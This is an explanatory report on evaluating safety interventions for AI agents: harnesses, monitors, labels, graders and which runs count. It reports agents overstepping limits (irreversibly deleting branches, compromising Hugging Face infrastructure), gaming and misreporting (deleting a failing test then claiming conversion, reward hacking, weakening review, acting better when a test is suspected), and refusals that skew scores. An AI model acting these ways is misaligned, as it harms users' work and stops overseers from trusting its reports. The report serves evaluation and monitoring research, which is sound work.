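# Running agents, monitoring them and scoring the results: how safety interventions for AI agents are evaluated

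## What does the pipeline consist of, and what question does it answer?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to complete a task over many steps. Companies use agents to write software, operate computers and deal with customers. The tools agents need for this work, such as a command line, a payment system or a mailbox, also let them do damage, so developers add safety measures, called interventions. An intervention might be a second model that checks each action before it runs, a rule that forbids certain commands, a warning in the agent's instructions, or extra training. Researchers test an intervention by giving an agent the same tasks with and without it, and counting how often the agent does something unsafe and how often it completes the task. The evaluation pipeline is the series of steps from choosing the tasks to comparing the counts.

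Such interventions are already in everyday use. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Anthropic then built a classifier that judges actions in the user's place. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several Anthropic subscription plans have used this classifier by default, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

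### An agent that tidies repositories

A software company keeps its code in project folders called repositories. A program called Git keeps the full history of each one. A branch is a separate line of work inside a repository. Developers have branches on their own computers and on a shared server, and old ones pile up in both places, so somebody asks an agent to "clean up old branches".

That request comes from a real incident. In the version that Anthropic adapted from its internal log, the agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, and the deletion could not be undone. Anthropic attributes the incident to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative the user had not intended. This did not require a hostile aim.

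To turn the incident into a test, researchers need a clear rule. Suppose the company lets the agent delete only "merged" branches, those whose work has already gone into the main version of the code. Of thirty old-looking branches on the server, twenty-eight are merged and two hold a colleague's unfinished work. An agent that deletes the twenty-eight and leaves the other two has done the job safely.

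A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent through the scaffold, which consists of the prompts that describe the job, the tool that executes Git commands, and the control loop that returns each command's output to the model and prompts it for the next step. The environment is everything the agent acts on during the test, in this case copies of the repositories, a stand-in for the server, and perhaps a simulated colleague who answers questions. Because these are copies, a wrong deletion doesn't destroy anyone's work. The harness is the software that starts the agent, enforces limits on time or number of steps, records what happens, and calls the program that scores the result.

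A run is one attempt at one task, from the first instruction to the end, and a transcript is the stored record of a run. Terms vary between publications. For example, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for a run and "agent harness" for a scaffold, so readers who see "harness" elsewhere have to check which software it refers to.

### From tasks to comparison

The pipeline has seven stages: choosing tasks, running the agent, storing the transcripts, applying the monitor, labeling the runs, grading the tasks, and comparing the conditions.

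A suitable task leaves room for both safe and unsafe behaviour. If an agent were allowed to delete every old branch, it could not fail on safety, and if the job required destroying a colleague's work, it could not finish safely. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) adapted 40 existing tasks into 45 new ones for agents that operate a desktop computer. They kept the instructions but altered the environment so that it offered both a tempting unsafe shortcut and a safe way to finish. One instruction was to clear the user's YouTube history, and the altered browser also contained history from other sites, which an agent could easily delete too. They used only tasks that their agent could complete in the original form, so that failures were unlikely to result from a lack of skill.

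The harness then runs the agent on each task, often several times, because a model's output varies between attempts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the material worth storing into inputs, execution and outputs. For the branch task, the inputs are the request, the company's rule and the list of tools. The execution is the sequence of commands, their results and any reasoning the model wrote down. The outputs are the agent's final submission and its score. If the transcript lacks the company's rule, a later reader cannot tell whether a deletion was permitted or forbidden.

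A monitor, which can be a rule, model or classifier, then reads the agent's actions or transcript and scores how unsafe they look. When the score reaches a chosen threshold, the monitor raises a flag. A crude monitor for the branch task would flag every command that deletes something on the server, including the twenty-eight deletions the company wants. A better one would also check each branch against the rule.

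A monitor becomes an intervention only when the harness lets it act, for example by blocking a command, because scoring alone does not change what the agent does. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a mechanism for this. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, a person can approve or reject each of the agent's tool calls, or terminate the run.

In a replay evaluation, the monitor scores stored transcripts, so it cannot affect what the agent did. In a live evaluation, the intervention is active while the agent runs, so blocking a command can change everything the agent does afterwards. *SafeMCP* (2026) therefore treats stored runs as adequate for guardrails that only stop an agent, but not for guardrails that alter its later steps.

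In *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) describe an early example of a monitor that could stop an agent. They wanted to test AutoGPT, an open-source agent, on the open internet, where a bad action could do real harm. Their monitor, a language model, checked each action that touched the internet or the file system before it ran, gave it a safety score from 0 to 100, and halted the test if the score was too low. To measure the monitor, they used 1,965 stored outputs from 422 attempts at 29 tasks. They checked 100 outputs by hand and found one that was off-task and none that was unsafe, so they wrote 57 bad outputs themselves (30 unsafe, 27 off-task) and replaced 30% of the originals with these.

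The monitor caught 98.3% of the bad outputs in the held-out test data. That is encouraging for a first attempt, but nearly 600 of the examples were repeats of just 57 texts. The figure also doesn't show how many tasks AutoGPT would still have finished with the monitor switched on.

To measure how often flags are wrong, researchers need a label, a reference judgement of whether the action or run was in fact unsafe. The label must be independent of the monitor, because a monitor scored against its own labels would always get a perfect score. In the branch task, a short script can do most of the labelling by comparing the server's branches before and after the run and checking whether any missing branch was unmerged. Other behaviour, such as reading a colleague's private notes while pursuing a legitimate goal, requires human judgement.

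The grader, which may be a test, a rule or a model, decides whether the agent completed its task. Anthropic warns against relying on the agent's own report, because a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. The tidying agent may likewise report success without having deleted any merged branches, so the grader should inspect the repository.

A grade cannot replace the label either. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that get the same failing score, one for a minor syntax error and the other for deleting an entire Git branch. A destructive run can also pass. If an agent deletes all thirty branches, a grader that checks only whether the merged ones are gone will pass it.

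### One row per run

Suppose the researchers run each of four tidying tasks twice, once with no intervention and once with a monitor that blocks whatever it flags. The table below shows invented results. For the runs without an intervention, the monitor scored the transcripts afterwards. "Unsafe" refers to what the agent actually did, so a deletion that the monitor blocked does not count.

| Task | Condition | Valid | Unsafe | Flagged | Completed |
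|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete merged branches | No intervention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Archive unused repositories | No intervention | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Remove duplicate files | No intervention | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Update the readme files | No intervention | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Delete merged branches | Monitor blocks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Archive unused repositories | Monitor blocks | Yes | No | Yes | No |
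| Remove duplicate files | Monitor blocks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Update the readme files | Monitor blocks | No | – | – | – |

On the branch task, the monitor worked as intended. It blocked the command that would have deleted the colleague's work, and the agent finished the task with a narrower command. On the archiving task, the monitor blocked a harmless command and the agent gave up. The monitor missed the unsafe step in both runs of the duplicate-files task. The last run is invalid because the server went down before the agent could do anything, so it provides no evidence about the agent's behaviour.

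That leaves three tasks with a valid run in each condition. Unsafe runs fell from two to one, and completed runs fell from three to two. Safe completions, in which the agent finished the task and did nothing unsafe, stayed at one, though on a different task. If the researchers had kept the invalid run and recorded it as "not completed", they would have attributed to the monitor a second lost task that the server caused.

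Evaluation software can produce most of this table automatically. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes functions that convert Inspect's stored logs into a table with one row per sample (Inspect's closest term for a run) and columns for scores, errors, limits and retries. The "valid" column usually takes more work, because a badly configured environment may not cause an error message. UK AISI's *Scanners* describes programs that search transcripts for such problems during or after the evaluation. Their results are sometimes wrong, so UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends checking a subset of them against a trusted answer.

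### Why the comparison needs both outcomes

The table shows how much unsafe behaviour the intervention prevents, and how much useful work it prevents, compared with no intervention. Both measurements are needed because it is easy to prevent unsafe behaviour if useful work doesn't matter. An agent that does nothing is never unsafe, and a monitor that blocks every command would prevent every wrongful deletion but leave all thirty branches on the server.

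In practice, some agents look safe because they achieve little. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight phone-operating agents on risky moments from real apps, such as a payment screen, and classified each agent's next action as safe, unsafe or not useful. AutoGLM 9B took the unsafe action in 9.5% of cases, slightly less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.4%, but it took the safe action in only 19.0% of cases, compared with 62.0% for Gemini. In the remaining 71.5%, AutoGLM did nothing useful, for instance by tapping elsewhere on the screen. This kind of harmlessness may well disappear once the agent gets better at using a phone.

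Refusal raises a similar difficulty. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusing is not safe in itself, because it leaves the user without help, and that the safe course is usually to do the task within the authority the user has granted. For the tidying agent, this means deleting twenty-eight branches, so an evaluation that gave full marks for refusing would reward the wrong behaviour.

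Interventions other than monitors are also evaluated on safety and helpfulness. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told agents to quit whenever they could not rule out harm or lacked the information to act safely. Across 12 models and 144 simulated scenarios, safety rose by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03.

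Safety appears to improve with almost no loss of helpfulness, but one model's results make the helpfulness score harder to interpret. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of its tasks but lost only 0.015 points of helpfulness. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents mostly quit tasks they would have got wrong anyway. This is plausible, since the model had scored only about 1 out of 3 before the change. Another possibility is that the grader, itself a language model, gave some credit for stopping politely. We can't distinguish these explanations from the average scores, but a column recording whether each task was completed would help.

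In Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's comparison, the agent without an intervention completed all 45 tasks, 28 of them safely and 17 while violating a safety constraint. They then added a guardrail, a model that had correctly classified 79.9% of 324 human-labelled actions. When the guardrail blocked an action, it returned the reason to the agent, which could then propose another action. The run ended after three rejected proposals at the same point.

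With the guardrail on, the agent again completed 28 tasks safely. Unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15, and two runs ended early. The safe total stayed the same because one unsafe run became safe, while the guardrail halted one run that had been safe without it. It also halted a run that had been unsafe. Only three of the 45 runs came out differently, so few that ordinary variation between attempts could account for them.

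## How are the agent's runs produced, and which of them count?

The harness produces each run with a short loop. The table below shows each step of the loop for the agent that tidies repositories and lists what researchers need to record, because changing any of these details can change the result.

| Step | On the branch task | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reset the environment | Restore the thirty old branches, two of them unmerged | Starting files, network access, memory and processor limits |
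| 2. Load the instructions | The request, the company's rule and the tool descriptions | Full text of every prompt, scaffold version |
| 3. Sample the model's next step | The model writes a comment and a Git command | Model version, host, reasoning effort, sampling settings |
| 4. Execute the tool call | Git lists the branches | Tool versions, errors, retries |
| 5. Append the result | The list joins the conversation | Any shortening of long outputs |
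| 6. Check the stop conditions | Return to step 3 unless the agent has finished or a budget has run out | Limits on tokens, time and steps, and which one ended the run |
| 7. Save everything | The transcript and the final state of the server | Number of repeats, and every run started |

A token is a word or part of a word. In step 3 the model builds its reply one token at a time and picks each token partly at random, which researchers call sampling.

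The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a real version of the loop, in which agents searched a practice computer system for a hidden string of text. If the model's reply contained no tool call, the scaffold inserted a message asking the model to continue. A run ended when the agent submitted the right string, when the conversation became too long for the model to read at once, or when the model had used 2.5 million tokens. Agents could submit any number of wrong strings.

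### Settings that change the result

Much of the evidence about these settings comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public harness and ranking for agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of 9 models on 9 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The runs cost about $40,000. The harness used hundreds of virtual machines in parallel, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours, and saved every call to a model.

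Those saved calls revealed an error that was not visible in the scores. In TAU-bench, one of the benchmarks, agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Its official scaffold shows the model some worked examples before each task. After spending about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that the examples included tasks from the test itself, so they threw out all the scaffold's results. In a safety evaluation, a leak like this could make an agent look careful when it was only copying a worked example.

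The starting state of the environment can also contain more than the researchers intended. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, checked runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, and found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes came from retrieving an existing fix. When Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. An incomplete reset can leave the environment with less than intended. If the harness fails to restore the branches after the first run, the agent has little left to delete in the second, rightly or wrongly. Test runs also need containment. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026)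 analyses this incident.

A model can receive conflicting instructions from the benchmark, the scaffold and sometimes the company that provides the model. The instructions in AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, are to return a blank answer if the agent cannot find the information. The scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues used with it had instructions to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore returned an explanation of why they were abstaining, which the grader marked as a wrong answer.

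A model's name doesn't fully identify the model. Together AI, a company that hosts open models, began serving a newer version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name the day the new version was released. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to various hosts, could by default serve the same model at different numerical precision from one call to the next. If researchers do all their baseline runs in May and all their monitored runs in June, and the host swaps the model in between, the effect of the swap will look like an effect of the monitor. Alternating the two conditions over the same days protects against this.

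Reasoning effort sets how much text the model may write for itself before it acts. Higher effort does not reliably improve accuracy, which was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues. Effort levels are also hard to compare between developers. A widely used library for connecting to models translates "high" into 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI does not publish what its levels mean. The UK AI Security Institute set reasoning to "high" for every reasoning model it tested, but two models from one developer hardly used any reasoning. Researchers should therefore record the number of reasoning tokens a model used as well as the setting.

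Sampling makes the outcome vary even when every setting stays the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, analyzes 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, another benchmark of software repairs, with three models and two scaffolds. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. Some researchers try to remove this variation by using a temperature of zero, since temperature controls the randomness of sampling. The standard deviation was still above 1.5 points at that setting. Measuring the variation requires repeated runs, which are expensive. Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run for most of their combinations.

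The budget in step 6 affects safety as well as performance. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that cybersecurity agents keep improving as their token budget grows by orders of magnitude. A smaller budget also leaves the agent less time to act unsafely.

### How far a result depends on the scaffold

The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in a scaffold called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. A ranking of the models would therefore depend on which scaffold the researchers picked.

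*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured this dependence using data from the same leaderboard, which had by then grown to 29,923 runs, and from a second collection of benchmarks. It estimated how closely results from two scaffolds agree when the models and tasks are the same. The estimates ranged from 0.151 to 0.852 across benchmarks, where 1 is perfect agreement.

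Adding tasks does not solve the problem. Let V be the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models, and W the variance that comes from particular models suiting particular scaffolds. With *n* scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark can rise no higher than

V / (V + W/*n*).

If V and W are equal, the ceiling on reliability is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four. Hardy and colleagues calculated from the leaderboard's data that adding even infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10.

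When they ranked fixed pairs of model and scaffold instead, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99. This is encouraging for tests of interventions, which usually compare one fixed agent with and without a safeguard. It doesn't show that a monitor tested in one scaffold will help as much in another. The data also concern completed tasks, and rates of unsafe behaviour may depend on the scaffold more or less strongly than completion rates do.

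### Machines and time limits

When an agent writes and runs programs, the size of the computer it uses affects its score. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the company noticed this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, did not match the public leaderboard and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of machine errors.

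The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated that amount as a strict ceiling and killed any run that went over it, even for a moment. The public leaderboard's system was more lenient. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from the strict ceiling to no ceiling.

Machine errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strict ceiling to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no ceiling. Up to the threefold level, the agent's success rate barely changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between that level and no ceiling, success rose by almost 4 percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6. The agent could now use approaches that the limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages. Success rose by 6 percentage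 points in total from the strictest setting to the most generous.

So extra resources first make the test more stable and then make it easier. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the system kills the run, with the two chosen so that scores at both levels are statistically indistinguishable. The size of the effect varies by benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

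Anthropic measured only success, not unsafe actions, but the same limits can affect tests of a safeguard. If a monitor adds five seconds to each of 100 steps, and the harness stops every run after thirty minutes, the agent loses more than eight minutes of working time. It may then finish fewer tasks and take fewer unsafe actions, even if the monitor never blocks anything.

### Failures that look like results

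The score often doesn't show that a tool failed. When an agent sends more requests than a provider allows, some scaffolds neither retry nor report the error, so the harness records a wrong answer. Kapoor and colleagues searched their transcripts for such obstacles, including browser crashes, missing files and software that would not install. They found at least one in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks.

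Discarding all of those runs would be a mistake, because agents can work around some obstacles. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the same search found an obstacle in 28% of the runs that had solved at least part of their task. An agent that met an obstacle and failed might also have failed without it. To find out, researchers would have to remove the obstacle and restart the run from the point of failure, which Kapoor and colleagues could not afford.

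Refusals are even easier to misread. The UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which had attempted 71 tasks ten times. One model, B4, refused in about 30% of its runs, usually by submitting an apology as its answer. The scaffold treated each apology as a wrong answer and let the run continue, so these transcripts reached about 800 messages. B4 called the submission tool 60,000 times in its 710 runs.

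The harness had scored B4's refusals as failed attempts, and the Institute concluded that it could not tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused. In a safety evaluation, the same refusals would count as safe. If two agents each act unsafely in 10% of the tasks they attempt, but one refuses 30% of its tasks and the other refuses none, the first agent's unsafe rate across all tasks is 7% and the second's is 10%. The first looks safer, although it is no more careful on the tasks it attempts.

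Three other models of the nine gave up less openly. They began some tasks but later stopped using their tools, asked the user for help or declared the task impossible. A simple search for apologies will miss many such cases. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", and found that models refused in too many different ways for the search to work.

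Sometimes the refusal comes from the provider's safety system. Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw this happen on about 8% of tasks and included the older model's answers in the score. Another tester, Vals AI, published two scores, one with the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Publishing both is better, since a reader may want to know about the model alone or about the service customers get.

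### Simulated people

Many tasks involve a customer or colleague, usually played by a second language model, and the choice of that model changes the agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on TAU-bench's 115 shop tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

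They also recruited real people to play the customer in 18 tasks, sorted into six levels by how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, fairly close to the 50% that the sorting implies for the simulated customer. The differences were larger at some levels. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and on the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

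Part of the first gap may be luck, because a task that fails five times in a row will sometimes succeed on a sixth attempt with the same simulated customer. Luck doesn't explain the second gap well, although each level contained only three tasks. The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). Testing with a single simulated customer cannot reveal this difference.

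The choice of simulated user can affect scores even when the agent is a newer model. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and tried seven models as the simulated user. The average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. In 24.4% of successful runs, the simulated user had broken its instructions, most often by giving out information before the agent asked for it. In one run, it claimed to be switching off a phone's airplane mode but did not.

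Early disclosure hardly changed the success rate, so nobody would notice it from the scores. But it did change what the runs tested, because the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful runs. This could be serious for safety tests, since if a simulated customer volunteers identification at the start, the run cannot show whether the agent would have opened the account without it. The exact percentage is uncertain because a language model judged these violations and one author checked only a small sample of its judgements.

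The most direct check on simulated users is to replace them with people, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) does on 165 tasks, while keeping the agent and the scoring the same. Where that is too expensive, researchers can at least use the same simulated user in both conditions and read some of its messages.

### When the model recognises the test

An agent may also behave differently because it has worked out that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It is easiest to observe when it is verbalised, meaning that the model writes in its reasoning that the situation looks like a test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, lists Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among the models that have done this. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does it significantly more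 than earlier models.

Models are often right when asked directly whether they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. A model that always answered "test" would score 100% on this measure, so interpreting it also requires the share of real conversations that the model mistakes for tests.

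*SayDo* (2026) measured whether models that control simulated robots behave differently when they suspect a test. On hazardous tasks where the models' reasoning was visible, they suspected a test in 19% of runs that required a single reply, and in 6% of runs where the model acted, saw the result and acted again. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of the runs in which a model suspected a test. It acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and in 39% of its other runs.

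This could mean that suspicion makes the model more careful, or that the most obviously dangerous tasks prompt both suspicion and caution. But in one run, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, and still carried out the hazardous instruction.

An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence about cause. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the company's account. Researchers found and suppressed a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. The model then voiced suspicion less often, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately. Random changes of the same kind to its internal activity had much smaller effects. Suppressing the pattern may have altered other things too, but the result suggests that some of the model's good behaviour in tests depends on recognising that it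 is being tested.

Evaluators have begun to limit their conclusions when models suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced this suspicion so often. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what it can conclude from its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra.

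More realistic environments help keep models from suspecting a test. The UK AI Security Institute built a scaffold that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often in it than in the open-source framework it was built from. Evaluators also need to remove small clues that a run is a test. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark". Dubois and colleagues say researchers noticed this only later.

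Reporting the unsafe rate separately for runs in which the agent does and does not voice suspicion of a test keeps all the information. If researchers discard the suspicious runs instead, the remaining runs may come from easier or less dangerous tasks, and they can still include some in which the model suspected a test without writing so. Researchers should also compare the amount of suspicion between conditions, because a message that a monitor has blocked a command may suggest to the agent that somebody is testing it.

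### Which runs count

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. 30 crash early, and 10 of the remaining 70 are unsafe. The unsafe rate is 10% if all 100 runs count, but 14% if only the 70 that finished do.

In the lower figure, every crashed run counts as safe, although nobody knows what the agent would have done. The higher figure is based on the assumption that the crashed runs would have been unsafe as often as the others. That may also be wrong, because Anthropic's measurements suggest that demanding tasks crash more often. Without any assumption about the crashed runs, we can only say that between 10% and 40% of all runs would have been unsafe.

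Which runs researchers count can decide whether an intervention appears to work. Suppose the researchers now switch on a monitor, and unrelated server trouble ends 45 of the next 100 runs early. Eight of the other 55 are unsafe. The unsafe rate falls from 10% to 8% if all runs count, but rises from 14.3% to 14.5% if only finished runs count.

Researchers should therefore decide which runs to exclude before they see any results. Otherwise they can always find a technical reason to drop a run that spoils the outcome, and they may do it without noticing. The rules should depend on what caused the problem and not on whether the run looks good or bad. Dubois and colleagues note that the right choice depends on the purpose of the analysis, so the same run may count for one measurement and not for another. A reasonable set of rules looks like this:

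| What happened | Task completion | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| A server or tool failed and ended the run | Exclude | Exclude, but report any unsafe action |
| The environment made the task impossible | Exclude | Exclude, but report any unsafe action |
| The agent used up its budget | Count as not completed | Count |
| The agent refused or gave up | Count as not completed | Count, and report separately |
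| The provider blocked or replaced the model | Report with and without | Report with and without |
| The intervention stopped or delayed the agent | Count as completed or not | Count |

The last row covers timeouts caused by the monitor, which are often mistaken for technical faults. A task lost this way counts against the monitor.

The first two rows leave some unsafe actions out of the rate. This may seem too strict, but including crashed runs only when they were unsafe would push the rate up. For example, suppose the agent had already done something unsafe in four of the thirty crashed runs. If the researchers add those four and leave out the other 26, they get 14 unsafe runs out of 74, or 19%.

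Such incidents are still worth reporting separately. The UK AI Security Institute once ran a cybersecurity task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, and the agent's attempts to cheat set off a security alert. The run gave no evidence of whether the agent could solve the task, but it was one of the most important safety findings of the exercise.

Wherever possible, a script without access to the condition or the score should apply the rules for which runs count. If researchers replace an invalid run, they should repeat the same task in the same condition, and they should never repeat a run merely because the agent failed. If a task cannot run at all in one condition, they should remove it from both. Even prominent results sometimes omit tasks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and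 o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble.

Finally, researchers should report how many runs they started, how many they excluded in each condition, and why. Jain and Sandhu, for example, report in one sentence that they scored 2,618 of 2,625 runs, lost two to infrastructure errors, and could not score five because none of their criteria applied.

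## Where do the unsafe runs come from, and who labels them?

To measure how often a monitor misses unsafe behaviour, researchers need runs they know are unsafe. These runs are scarce because agents behave acceptably most of the time. Anthropic, for example, had only 52 real actions for testing whether auto mode, its classifier for Claude Code, stops what it should.

Researchers can search real sessions for unsafe behaviour, give agents tasks designed to elicit it, or have a model write unsafe transcripts. Real sessions provide the most realistic examples, but researchers can get more examples by having a model write them.

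### Searching real sessions

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, searched about 8,600 real coding agent sessions for overselling and monitor evasion. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce, the research organisation that published the study. An agent oversells when it makes its work sound more complete or better checked than it is. In one case, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. Monitor evasion means weakening testing or review without the user's permission.

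A language model labelled each session using a written rubric. It recorded whether the behaviour occurred, whether this was a close call, and whether the case was severe. Severe cases included blatant and persistent misbehaviour, signs of malicious intent, and serious consequences, such as damage that is hard to undo.

In SWE-chat, a public collection, 1.9% of sessions contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% contained severe overselling, or roughly 95 and 86 sessions. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. A researcher with only Transluce's sessions would therefore have almost no severe cases to test a monitor on.

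Real sessions are useful because the agent has no test to recognise, nobody has steered it towards harm, and the collection can show how common a behaviour is among those users. But the set of known unsafe sessions contains only what the labelling model found, so a monitor that resembles this model will appear to miss very little. To estimate what both the model and the monitor missed, somebody has to read a random sample of the sessions that the model labelled safe. The sample must be large, because even if a reader found no severe monitor evasion in 300 such sessions, the true rate among them could still be as high as 1%. In SWE-chat, that rate would mean nearly 50 severe cases beyond the 95 already found.

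The UK AI Security Institute had the same difficulty when it used a monitor to find cheating in its capability tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples of cheating found by hand. Because the monitor may still have missed some cases, the Institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

Even in real sessions, a monitor can flag the unsafe ones for the wrong reason. If most of them come from a few projects, the monitor may score well just by recognizing those projects' names. Researchers can check for this by comparing unsafe and safe sessions from the same project.

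### Planting a temptation

A task with a planted shortcut produces unsafe runs much faster. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In early experiments with an existing system for automated research, they saw no clear cheating, even when they told agents that strong results were essential for a funding demonstration. They then built three tasks in which cheating was easy.

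In each task, the agent writes a program that predicts a value for every row of a data table. The agent can check its score on a public test set any number of times. In one task, several rows come from the same source, such as many purchases by one customer. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test set, so a program can look up a source's earlier values instead of learning to predict. This fails on a hidden test set, where all the sources are new. Another task has near-identical rows in the training data and the public test set. In the last task, the answers are random, as if decided by coin flips, so a program written without cheating gets about 50% right and the agent should report that there is nothing to learn.

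Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents on 180 versions of these tasks. Two language models judged the runs and, on average, classified 57.1% as reward hacking. Scores on the hidden test supported these labels, but the check was not independent because the judges had seen those scores. On tasks scored by accuracy, the median gap between public and hidden results was 25 percentage points in runs judged to be hacking and 0.5 points in the others.

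One agent, Kimi K2.5, logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. It hacked in 20.8% of all its runs, and in 46.8% of those in which it logged at least one experiment. The 99 runs count if Kimi responded without attempting the task, but they are invalid if its provider returned empty replies. Prasad and colleagues could not tell from the stored files which had happened.

Planted shortcuts can show whether an agent cheats when given the chance and whether a monitor notices, but not how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where such chances may be rare. The unsafe runs are also similar to one another. In the task with shared sources, every row has an identifier beginning with "entity", so a monitor could flag any program that uses the identifier column without considering whether the use is legitimate.

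A monitor may even score well using only the task. The judges found hacking in 82.5% of runs with shared sources, 72.5% of runs with near-identical rows, and 16.3% of runs with coin flips. A monitor that flagged every run of the first two tasks and no run of the last would catch about 90% of the hacking and flag about 35% of the honest runs. Its detection rate would look impressive even though it ignored everything the agent did. Researchers should therefore report results for each task separately.

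### Writing the transcripts

Researchers can also produce transcripts without running an agent. For *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) first had a model plan each transcript, including the user's request, the tools, the point at which a risk appears, and whether the agent handles it safely. Other models then wrote the tool calls, the tools' replies and the agent's messages. The collection has 1,000 transcripts, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, averaging nine turns each.

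This method lets researchers choose which harms to cover. Li and colleagues varied the source of the risk, the agent's mistake and the resulting damage. In some of their transcripts, a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later. They also wrote safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, so that a monitor could not succeed by recognising the topic. But a monitor might still learn to rely on other clues, such as treating any expression of caution as a sign of safety, because the agent resists the risk in some safe versions.

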